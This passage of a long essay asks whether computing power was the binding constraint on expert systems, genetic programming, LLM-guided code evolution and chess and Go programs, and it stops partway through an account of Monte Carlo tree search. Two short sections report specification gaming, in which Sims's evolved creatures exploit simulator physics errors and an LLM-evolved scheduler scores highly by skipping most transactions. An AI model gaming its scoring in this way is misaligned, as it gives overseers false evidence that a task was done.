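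Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. At the pace of the first version, 1,000 rules per person-year, keeping up would have taken three people working full-time. It probably took more, because a new rule can interfere with old ones. When several rules apply, XCON's rule language runs the one that fits the situation most specifically, so adding a rule can stop another from running. The number of pairs that might conflict grows from about 31,000 with 250 rules to 19 million with 6,200. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which prevents most of these conflicts, but a programmer still has to know which ones remain.

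### Why the bottleneck was hard to remove

In a 1977 paper, Feigenbaum called acquiring specialised knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs. The phrase "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" became standard in the following decade, and the textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* still traces the idea to his paper.

Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that this private knowledge comes out only when somebody questions the expert closely about many particular cases. This matches McDermott's experience at Digital. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that some tasks have no human expert to interview.

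Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases slightly outside their rules. MYCIN's rules covered infections, so it could not recognize that a patient's real problem was something else. Specialists also leave out what everybody knows. Lenat (1995) gives examples of such knowledge that the Cyc project was entering by hand: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A medical program without such facts might accept a patient record with the age and weight swapped.

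Brittleness mattered less when a person prepared the case and checked the answer. Moravec told Hanson that people can do the hard parts of a problem for ordinary computers, including getting data from the physical world. MYCIN depended on a doctor to examine the patient and on laboratory staff to look through the microscope.

### A machine a thousand times faster

A much faster computer would have done little to improve XCON's accuracy, because the errors in the formal test came from wrong rules or wrong descriptions of components. Digital also could not have replaced the rules with brute-force search. McDermott estimated that configuring a computer takes about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each, which makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, possible paths. A machine a thousand times faster could search only about six steps further, since 3⁶ is 729.

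Matching rules to facts did take much more computation as the number of rules grew. XCON's rule language, OPS, in principle compares every rule with the current facts at every step. With 6,200 rules and 1,000 steps, that is 6.2 million checks per order. At a thousand instructions per check, which is a guess, a 1-MIPS computer would need about an hour and three-quarters. Charles Forgy, who developed OPS, avoided most of this work with his Rete algorithm, which stores which conditions already hold and rechecks only those that the last step could have affected. This reduced the need for computing power without faster hardware.

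Hardware also got faster. From the early 1980s, Symbolics and other companies sold workstations designed to run LISP, the language of many expert systems. Programmers liked them partly because they could inspect and change a program while it was running, which probably saved more labour than the speed did. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations ran LISP well enough for less money, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. Neither the LISP machines nor Japan's inference machines, which were faster still, removed the need to encode knowledge.

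Faster computers would have helped programs that reasoned from general principles. For example, a program that can simulate a circuit can derive the symptoms of a fault, so nobody has to write a rule for each one. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged this kind of reasoning too slow for the computers of the time and noted that most working systems relied on knowledge that experts had put into words. Faster computers could have replaced some of the interviews with experts, but only where the principles were known and somebody had encoded them.

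Cyc had a similar problem. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write that if a logical language can express anything people say in English, drawing conclusions in it is "much too slow" without special techniques. They say that Cyc's developers found such techniques and that the program can now reason in real time.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc comes closest to a direct test, because the project began in 1984 and continued as computers improved. If computing power doubled every two years, Cyc's machines were about 65,000 times faster in 2016 than at the start. Liu's *Cyc* gives the project's totals after forty years, and the table compares them with Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 estimate.

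| | 1987 estimate | After forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and other entries | Under 1 million | 30 million |
| Person-years | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |

Other published counts for 2017 are closer to 24 million entries, and estimates of the labour also vary, so these figures are approximate. The 1987 estimate was for enough knowledge to make a significant difference, not a finished system. Even so, the project took ten times as much labour as its founders had expected, and Liu finds no evidence that the result had general intelligence.

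Cyc's 30 million entries took 2,000 person-years, which comes to about eight minutes and $7 per entry at 2,000 working hours a year. That is far quicker than PUFF's hour per rule, perhaps because many of Cyc's entries are simple statements. Cyc's builders seem to have underestimated the number of entries they would need much more than the time each would take.

Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc spotted one potential case of insider dealing after inferring, from an old organisational chart, that two people who had sat next to each other must know each other. But even after thirty years of faster hardware, the company selling Cyc still interviewed specialists and read through documents to add knowledge for each new application.

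Cyc's failure makes it hard to argue that faster machines alone would have made hand-entered knowledge work. But Cyc is only one project, and a secretive one, so its failure doesn't prove that hand entry could never work.

### Learning the rules from data

People who think compute was the binding constraint can accept all this and reply that nobody should have been entering knowledge by hand. A program that learns from data uses computation to produce the knowledge that builders of expert systems had to get by interviewing experts. If fast enough computers could have learned that knowledge, the lack of compute was the underlying constraint.

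An early test came in the 1970s with Meta-Dendral, another program from Feigenbaum's group. It learned rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments. It first listed the breaks that could explain each measurement from a set of known molecules. Then it took the most general rule possible, in effect that anything can break off from anything, and gradually made it more specific. It dropped any version the evidence did not support and stopped when a rule covered too few molecules. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and checked them against counterexamples.

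Meta-Dendral's rules rivalled those that chemists had supplied by hand. It also found rules for a family of complex molecules whose theory chemists had not yet worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a leading chemistry journal published them in 1976. The computers of the 1970s were therefore fast enough to learn expert knowledge for this task.

But Meta-Dendral had advantages that programs in most fields lacked. The spectrometer produced numerical measurements, and the builders had already given the program a language of atoms and bonds for stating its rules. For MYCIN's evaluation, by contrast, a physician had to pick suitable cases from a hospital's past records, and somebody had to summarize each one. Digital did not have a complete machine-readable description of its own products. Assembling one for 420 components took about three person-months, the same as writing the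 first 250 rules.

Other programs of the period, such as Ross Quinlan's ID3, built decision trees from tables of examples and ran on ordinary computers. People still had to choose the columns and fill in the table. For narrow expertise in the 1980s, learning from examples mostly replaced a shortage of written rules with a shortage of suitable data. More computing power would have helped only after people had collected that data.

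### Broad knowledge from text

Common-sense knowledge is a better case for the compute-first reply, because people had already written about the world at length. GPT-2 was trained on 40 GB of text, which is about 7 billion words at six characters each. A typist working 2,000 hours a year at 60 words a minute produces 7.2 million words a year, so typing all of it would take roughly 900 person-years, less than half the labour that went into Cyc. Some text was already digital because newspapers and publishers used computers for typesetting.

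No available computer could have learned enough from it. A year on a 1-MIPS machine supplies about 3 × 10¹³ operations, at one instruction each. The Chinchilla rule suggests training on about 20 pieces of text (words or parts of words) per weight. At the usual six operations per weight for each piece, a year is enough for N weights, where

6 × N × 20N = 120N² ≈ 3 × 10¹³, so N ≈ 500,000.

Such a model would learn from only about 10 million pieces of text. A machine a thousand times faster, roughly a 1990 supercomputer, could have trained a model with 16 million weights in a year. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and used about 30,000 times as much compute as that run would have used, but it made many mistakes about everyday facts.

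The reply is therefore right that compute was far too scarce for learning broad knowledge. But researchers would not have seen this by adding compute in the amounts available at the time, because even a thousandfold increase would have produced only a somewhat better predictor of the next word. Researchers would also have needed a network that could use long passages of text, and backpropagation became widely known only two years after Cyc began.

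Language models also undermine one of the arguments for entering common sense by hand. Lenat thought facts like the one about peanut butter were unlikely to appear in textbooks, encyclopedias or magazines, because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. Yet models have learned a great deal of common sense from text. A fact that nobody states can still affect which sentences people write. Stories rarely mention that people must be awake to eat, for example, but their characters usually wake up before breakfast.

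Lenat and Marcus object that language models produce plausible answers instead of reliably correct ones. In one of their examples, ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They recommend combining language models with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. Their examples date from mid-2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Hand-written rules still have the advantage that users can trace an answer to its sources, and MYCIN's "why" command offered a simple form of this in the 1970s.

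## Genetic programming and the limits of evolutionary search

In genetic programming, people supply a way to score programs and a set of parts to build them from, and the computer finds a program by trial and error. This is close to the opposite of an expert system, in which people write the rules themselves. Genetic programming can use almost any amount of computing power, because a faster machine can always test more programs. It is a form of search, one of the two methods that Sutton expects to keep improving with compute. That makes it a good test of whether compute is enough without an efficient way to use it.

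Alan Turing suggested an "evolutionary search" for intelligent programs in 1948. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, did the most to turn the idea into a working method. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) reviews two decades of results.

### Breeding a formula

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 0, 2, 6 and 12 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The computer starts with a population of random formulas made from x, small numbers and arithmetic signs. It then repeats these steps:

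1. It runs every formula on the four test cases and adds up the errors. A low total means high fitness.
2. It selects parents at random, favouring the fitter formulas.
3. It makes most of the next generation by crossover, in which two parents swap randomly chosen pieces.
4. It makes a few more by mutation, which changes a random piece of one parent.

| Formula | Origin | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
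| x × x + 3 | First parent | 3, 4, 7, 12 | 6 |
| x + x | Second parent | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| x × x + x | Crossover: the 3 becomes an x | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 0 |
| 3 + x | Crossover: an x becomes the 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 |
| x × x × 3 | Mutation of the first parent | 0, 3, 12, 27 | 22 |

One swap produces both the right answer and a formula worse than either parent. Changing a single sign in the first parent more than triples its error.

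The cost of a run is

operations = population × generations × test cases × operations per test.

A run with 500 formulas, 50 generations, 50 test cases and 1,000 instructions per test takes 1.25 × 10⁹ instructions, or about 21 minutes at 1 MIPS. Designing an electrical circuit takes far more computation, because the computer has to simulate every candidate. Koza's largest machine had 1,000 Pentium II processors, each with room for about 10,000 candidates. If one simulation takes a tenth of a second, a generation of 10 million candidates takes 17 minutes and a hundred generations take 28 hours. A 1-MIPS computer would need more than a thousand years for the same run. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of the field, lists a run of about this size that designed an antenna in 22 hours.

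### Koza's claim about computing power

Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or doing well in a contest against people or human-written programs. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results from many research groups. He also related his own group's results to the machines that produced them.

| Machine | Period | Clock cycles per day | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
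|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | Circuits complete with their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 12 | Inventions patented in the 21st century |
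| The same, in 29-day runs | 2002 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | – | Two patentable new inventions |

Koza concludes that each roughly tenfold increase in computing power brought qualitatively more substantial results. His group also gave the computer the requirements of six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. Only one evolved design in each set infringed the patent, and the others met the same requirements in a different way.

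The ranking of the results is less convincing than the results themselves. A patent's date is a poor guide to how hard the invention is to find, and the Alpha machine produced fewer human-competitive results than the slower Parsytec. One result on Koza's list is a football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. The group also changed its methods, for example by starting to evolve instructions for growing a circuit from a simple initial one. Still, the later circuit runs would have taken years on an early machine, so more compute clearly helped with this kind of problem.

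Koza's computing power grew 13,900-fold between 1987 and 2000. He credits Moore's law, but a doubling every 18 months gives only about a 400-fold increase over that period. Most of the rest came from using many processors at once, which suits evolutionary search because each processor can test its own candidates. Koza's Pentiums only had to send a few per cent of their programs to neighbouring processors in each generation.

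As a result, some evolutionary researchers had far more compute than people who trained neural networks. Koza, Shipman and Stiffelman describe a ten-processor machine from 1999 that cost $18,000 and did about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a day. In ten hours, it could match the compute of a training run at the end of the pre-2010 trend. The 29-day run of 2002, which produced two improved designs for industrial controllers, used about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles. At one operation per cycle, that is twice the compute used to train AlexNet ten years later.

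The Pentiums could hardly have trained AlexNet. Each had 64 MB of memory, too little even to hold AlexNet's weights, and they communicated over ordinary office network cables. But the comparison shows that a project in 2002 could have as much compute as AlexNet used and still be limited by its method to a useful but narrow result.

### Creatures that learned to swim

The best-known products of artificial evolution needed much less computing. Karl Sims, who worked at Thinking Machines, evolved them on a CM-5 Connection Machine. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows creatures made of blocks that swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a green cube. Each creature's genes described both its body and the network that controlled its muscles, so the two evolved together. For swimming, fitness was mainly the distance a creature covered in a short simulation.

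A typical run had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. A hundred generations took about three hours on 32 processors. That is roughly 11 seconds of one processor's time for each of the 30,000 tests, about as long as the simulated swim itself.

Some of Sims's simulated creatures got high scores by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. Sims thought it would be difficult to write a score that selected for "interesting" behaviour. A computer a thousand times faster would have tested more swimming creatures, but someone would still have had to work out how to score them for intelligence.

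### Why more computing bought less than Koza hoped

Koza predicted in 2010 that faster computers would bring a growing flow of more impressive results from genetic programming, but the breakthroughs in vision, speech and language over the next decade came from neural networks trained with gradients. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, from 2011, was already more pessimistic, pointing out that although people had evolved sorting programs, nobody had evolved an operating system or a database.

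One reason is that a small change to a program can ruin it. Evolution works well when small changes usually alter fitness slightly, and badly when they alter it erratically. Koza's filters could be improved gradually. The best random circuit in one run had a single working capacitor, which already filtered the signal a little, and evolution built on it to produce a ladder of seven capacitors and seven coils like one patented in 1917. In the parity problem, by contrast, a program that ignores even one input gets exactly half the cases right, the same as guessing, so its score doesn't show whether it is closer to a solution.

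Size matters less when the parts of a problem are independent. In experiments with programs that behaved like n separate programs evolving side by side, the number of generations needed grew roughly as n × ln n. Going from 10 parts to 100 takes about 20 times as many generations, an increase that faster hardware could handle within a decade. Evolving an operating system is unlikely to scale that well, because its parts depend on one another.

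Evolved programs also tend to fill up with useless code, a problem known as bloat. For example, adding (x − x) × (anything) to the formula x × x + x doesn't change its output. Crossover inside the second pair of brackets does no harm, so a program with a lot of this padding is more likely to have children as fit as itself. Over many generations the programs get longer without getting better, and the computer spends more and more of its time running code that has no effect. Researchers can limit the length of programs or penalise long ones, but a strict limit may also rule out good solutions.

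Genetic programming works best where a computer can score a candidate quickly and accurately. Koza says simulators used most of the computing time for most of his 76 results, and he recommends the method for fields that have good simulators. Engineers had written them for circuits, lenses and antennas, but nobody had one for testing whether a program understood a story.

People also chose the building blocks. Koza argues that this took little expertise, because his group and others used each field's standard notation. For lenses, they needed only one operation, which added a surface with a given curvature and material at a given distance from the last one. This is a fair reply to the objection that people had built the answer into the parts. But lens designers had taken a long time to develop a notation in which every short list of numbers describes a possible lens, and AI researchers had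 no equally good notation for common sense.

### What a gradient adds

Evolutionary search can also train a neural network by changing the weights at random and keeping the changes that reduce the error. But running the network on an example gives only one number, the error. Backpropagation takes about three times as much computation per example and shows which way to change every weight.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the error of a network with N weights is

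E = ½(w₁² + … + w_N²),

which is a smooth bowl with its lowest point where every weight is zero. If R is the distance to that point, E is ½R². The gradient points directly away from the bottom, so one step of the right length in the opposite direction removes the whole error. A mutation moves the weights a distance s in a random direction. With many weights, nearly all of that movement is sideways, and only about s/√N of it is towards the bottom or away from it. Even when it is towards the bottom, the error changes by

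−sR/√N + ½s².

The best choice of s is R/√N, which reduces the error by ½R²/N, or one part in N. With 10,000 weights, halving the error takes about 7,000 successful mutations. Half of all mutations go the wrong way, so this requires about 14,000 tests, while following the gradient takes one step. Real networks have more complicated error surfaces and need many gradient steps too, but the disadvantage of mutation still tends to grow with the number of weights.

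Evolutionary search still has an advantage where there is no useful gradient. For example, one cannot add 0.01 of a capacitor to a circuit or change a plus sign slightly towards a minus sign. Evolutionary search also needs very little communication between processors, since each can test a candidate alone and report one score. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used this property to teach a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. Their program averaged many random changes to the weights, giving more weight to those that scored better, which gives a rough estimate of the gradient. On Atari video games, it needed three to ten times as much playing experience as a standard method that used backpropagation.

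In other large experiments, from 2017 onwards, Google researchers evolved only the layouts of image-recognition networks and trained each candidate's weights with backpropagation. The best layouts matched the best human designs, though the searches used hundreds of processors for days. In 2020 another Google group evolved whole learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations. On simple image tasks, the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, along with some later refinements. With enough compute, evolution could therefore find backpropagation, the idea that researchers had lacked in 1970. But by 2020 researchers knew what they were looking for, and had designed the search to test enormous numbers of very small programs quickly.

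### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random changes usually damage a program, so another way to improve evolution is to propose better changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) replaced handwritten mutation and crossover with large language models. The system, built at Google DeepMind, gives a model one program from a database, along with some earlier programs and their scores. The model suggests an edit, and the system runs the edited program, scores it, and adds the result to the database for later rounds.

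AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in that setting. It was also tried on more than 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres.

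FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, used small language models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve used stronger models and needed thousands, which suggests that better proposals can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The saving in compute was probably much smaller, because AlphaEvolve could spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, while FunSearch required tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. At those limits, a million of FunSearch's tests take as many hours as about 3,300 of AlphaEvolve's. For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for a solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model, which is expensive to run, then designs the search, and ordinary processors carry it out at low cost.

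Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small language model, and also when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting improvements build up. This suggests that both the quality of the model's proposals and the evolutionary search matter.

Later studies found less benefit from evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested several methods, with a $20 budget for each, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Asking a model for many independent programs did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four problems. Showing the model some earlier programs that ran, without favouring the best, did at least as well on six. How people set up the problem mattered more.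 On one problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that in a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The group also took programs from the middle of some mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run of 100 rounds.

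A fair comparison has to count all the computing. An evolutionary system shows the model a lot of earlier code, so each proposal takes about six times as much computing as it does in independent sampling, which asks for a new program each time. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, gave both approaches the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Evolution won by at most 5%, or did not win, in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where small improvements to a good program continued to help. These results may understate evolution's advantage, because it was still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had almost stopped.

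Like Sims's creatures, the evolved programs sometimes exploit faults in their scoring. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a scheduling program that scored about four times as high as any earlier one by scheduling one transaction out of a hundred and skipping the rest. The program appeared only because the group ran the search forty times, so the extra compute had made it easier to find a fault in the scoring.

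Evolutionary search still helps with some engineering problems. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports that evolved programs for managing mobile networks kept improving over 64 proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The comparison counts proposals instead of tokens, so it may overstate evolution's advantage. In *CoEvoP&R* (2026), a study of chip layout, most of the full system's gains depended on combining good proposals with repeated selection. Those gains were lost when evolution relied on random changes, and also when a language model was used without evolving its answers.

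Most of the recent work therefore credits better proposals and well-posed problems more than the amount of search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that a shortage of good ideas can hold such systems back, so its model reads the scientific literature before suggesting changes. But the ability to make good proposals also came from compute. AlphaEvolve's language models learned to write code by gradient training on enormous amounts of text, and Google probably used far more compute for that training than for the evolutionary search.

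## Chess and Go strength as a function of hardware speed

Koza had to judge for himself how impressive each result of genetic programming was, which makes it hard to say what a faster computer added. Board games give a cleaner measure, because two programs can play each other thousands of times. Elo ratings turn the scores into numbers. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

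1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. A researcher can measure how speed affects strength by matching a program against a copy of itself that has half the computing time.

### What each extra ply costs

The basic search that chess programs use is called minimax, and it assumes that each side always picks its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of this search and still choose the same move. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. The program checks every reply to A and finds that White will end up at least 3 points ahead. It then starts on B, and the first reply it tries leaves White only 1 point ahead. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1 point and the program can ignore the other replies to B.

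With W legal moves in every position, a full search to a depth of D plies has to score W^D final positions. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the smallest number that alpha-beta has to score, which Knuth and Moore proved in 1975:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. Chess has about 35 moves per position and Go about 250.

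| Plies | Chess, full search | Chess, best case | Go, full search | Go, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 62,500 | 499 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 3.9 billion | 124,999 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 31 million |

In the best case, searching two plies deeper multiplies the work by about W, so each extra ply multiplies it by √W on average, which is about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. At a million positions per second and three minutes per move, a chess program could search ten plies deep and a Go program only six.

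A program gets the full saving only if it always examines the best move first, and it saves nothing if it always examines the worst move first. Chess programs come fairly close to the best case by trying captures early, since a capture often refutes a bad move.

Alpha-beta pruning saves more computation the deeper a program searches, from a factor of about 600 at four plies to 21,000 at six. The saving at six plies equals the speedup from nearly thirty years of Moore's law. Marsland reports that the idea goes back to John McCarthy and his group at M.I.T. in the 1950s, so chess programmers had an efficient way to use faster computers almost from the start.

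### Belle and the value of a ply

Early chess programmers tried to imitate human thinking. In the late 1970s the program Chess 4.5 showed that fast, thorough search might work better. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories then helped build Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess, which became the first computer to reach national master rank.

Thompson also measured the value of search by playing copies of Belle against each other that differed only in how many plies they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In the first experiment, with depths from 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In the second, with depths from 4 to 9, the average was 217.

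These averages are uncertain because each match had only 20 games. If one copy scores 15 out of 20, its estimated lead is 191 points. But the standard error of that score is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the true lead could be from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz concluded that none of the experiments before 2000 had enough games per match to measure differences in strength reliably.

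Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, with one side always searching a ply deeper. The table converts gains per ply into gains per doubling of speed on the assumption that each extra ply takes six times as much computation, or about 2.6 doublings. The TechMate and Zugzwang experiments varied time or speed directly.

| Program | Comparison | Points per doubling |
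|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3 to 8 plies | About 95 |
| Belle, 1983 | 4 to 9 plies | About 84 |
| TechMate, 1988 | Different thinking times | 156 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Different numbers of processors | 109 |
| Fritz 6, 2000 | 7 plies against 6 | About 65 |
| Fritz 6, 2000 | 12 plies against 11 | About 32 |

Fritz's gains clearly diminished with depth. The deeper-searching copy lost about 11% of games at most of the depths tested, but the share of draws rose from 31% to 52% as depth increased. One likely reason is that each copy made fewer mistakes for the other to exploit. But at the depths programs could reach around 1980, doubling a machine's speed probably added about 100 rating points with no change to the program.

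That made progress unusually easy to forecast. Thompson recalled in 2005 that a rough calculation in the early 1980s had suggested a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001), the machine's 480 chess chips typically searched close to 200 million positions per second in quiet positions and about 100 million in complicated ones, and averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it searched every line to a depth of about 12.2 plies, within the range Thompson had forecast, and searched forcing lines much deeper.

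Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process each position as they did. At 200 million positions per second, that is

200,000,000 × 40,000 = 8 × 10¹² instructions per second,

or 8 million MIPS. Moravec put the equivalent speed at 3 million MIPS and Deep Blue's general-purpose speed at only about 1,000, so nearly all its power for chess came from the special chips.

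Such chips had for years given chess more computing power than the rest of AI had. In 1988 Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same designers, searched about 700,000 positions per second and became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It scored positions more simply than Deep Blue, but even at a guessed 4,000 instructions per position, its speed was equivalent to 2,800 MIPS. By Moravec's account, the typical AI researcher had about 1 MIPS.

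An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the formula for scoring positions, expanding it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. They also made the feature weights adjustable between games.

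The 1996 machine had searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. By the team's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, so the increase to 126 million would have added only 20 to 80. Better chess knowledge may well have contributed more to the difference between the matches, though six games are too few to tell. The hardware also made it practical to use more chess knowledge. In an ordinary program, each added feature slows the search, but Deep Blue's chips could take thousands of features into account without slowing down.

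### Modern programs on old processors

Later programmers found much more efficient ways to play chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how much this mattered by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could search. Hippke first estimated that the program would match Kasparov at 68 MIPS, which is about the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994 and a 44,000th of the speed Moravec attributed to Deep Blue.

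Hippke published more detailed measurements a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish was rated 2,802 when it searched 68,000 positions per move and 2,977 when it searched 137,000. It would therefore need to search about 86,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's level, which Hippke put at 2,860. Deep Blue searched about 260,000 times as many in three minutes. The table shows how long Stockfish would need on processors whose speed Hippke could find.

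| Processor | Year | Positions per second | Time for 86,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 14 seconds |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71 million | 0.001 seconds |

Hippke's revised graph suggests that a home computer could have beaten the world champion in 1997 at the earliest. But at three minutes per move, the usual pace of a championship game, the measurements suggest that even the 386 from 1989 was fast enough. This estimate is uncertain because Hippke gave Stockfish far more memory than a computer of that age had, and because ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings. If the program's rating is 200 points too high, the 386 would need about six minutes per move, but the 1995 Pentium would still need only one. If anyone had known how to write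 the program, a home computer could therefore probably have beaten the world champion by the mid-1990s, and a laboratory with a larger computer could have done it sooner.

Faster computers helped people find the ideas that seem to have been the binding constraint in chess. Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of fast games. A batch that takes the 2021 processor an hour would take the 1995 Pentium about 16 months. Programmers in 1995 could have tested at shallower depths, but they would have learned less about how a change affects play at full strength.

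In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed running old and new chess programs on old and new hardware. Hippke took up the proposal in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), first matching a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so modern hardware did not bring Rebel 6 anywhere near Stockfish's level.

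Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster in those years, but the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Eight times the compute gave Stockfish 3 another 189 rating points, or 63 per doubling. That was half the gap between the two versions in a rating list that includes many programs, and 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing its versions against each other. Hippke used only fast games, so hardware's share of the improvement may differ at longer time limits.

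*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* attributes more of the improvement to hardware. It covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Variation in compute accounts for 88% of the variation in rating, but that share also includes gains from better programs.

The value of faster hardware also depends on how strong the program already is. When Stockfish 8 searched only a few thousand positions per move, doubling that number added 335 rating points, but at about nine million positions, doubling added 14. By one estimate from Hippke's data, modern methods would have let a team win the 1995 world computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. Better methods mattered more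 for reaching the level of 2015, because old programs gained too little from additional speed. Compute was therefore probably the binding constraint on chess for most of the period before Deep Blue, and better software mattered more later.

### Why faster machines did little for Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the number of possible moves makes deep search slow. Even with perfect pruning, a machine a thousand times faster can search only two or three plies further in Go, compared with nearly four in chess.

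A bigger problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can get a useful score by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and a group that looks strong may be doomed by a fight that will take thirty more moves to resolve. Programmers wrote scoring rules to recognise territory and endangered groups, but these were often wrong. Searching more positions with unreliable rules also gives a program more chances to find one that it overrates.

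Go programs improved before 2006, but less steadily than computer hardware. From the late 1980s to 2000, the annual Ing Cup offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players when given a head start of extra stones. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three-year period. This suggests that progress depended on occasional improvements in programming. In 1997, the year Deep Blue won, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

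### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without the scoring formula. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays many games from the current position to the end, choosing most of the moves at random. It is easy to see who has won a finished game. The program repeats four steps:

1. It follows the most promising moves through the positions it has already examined.
2. It adds a new position.
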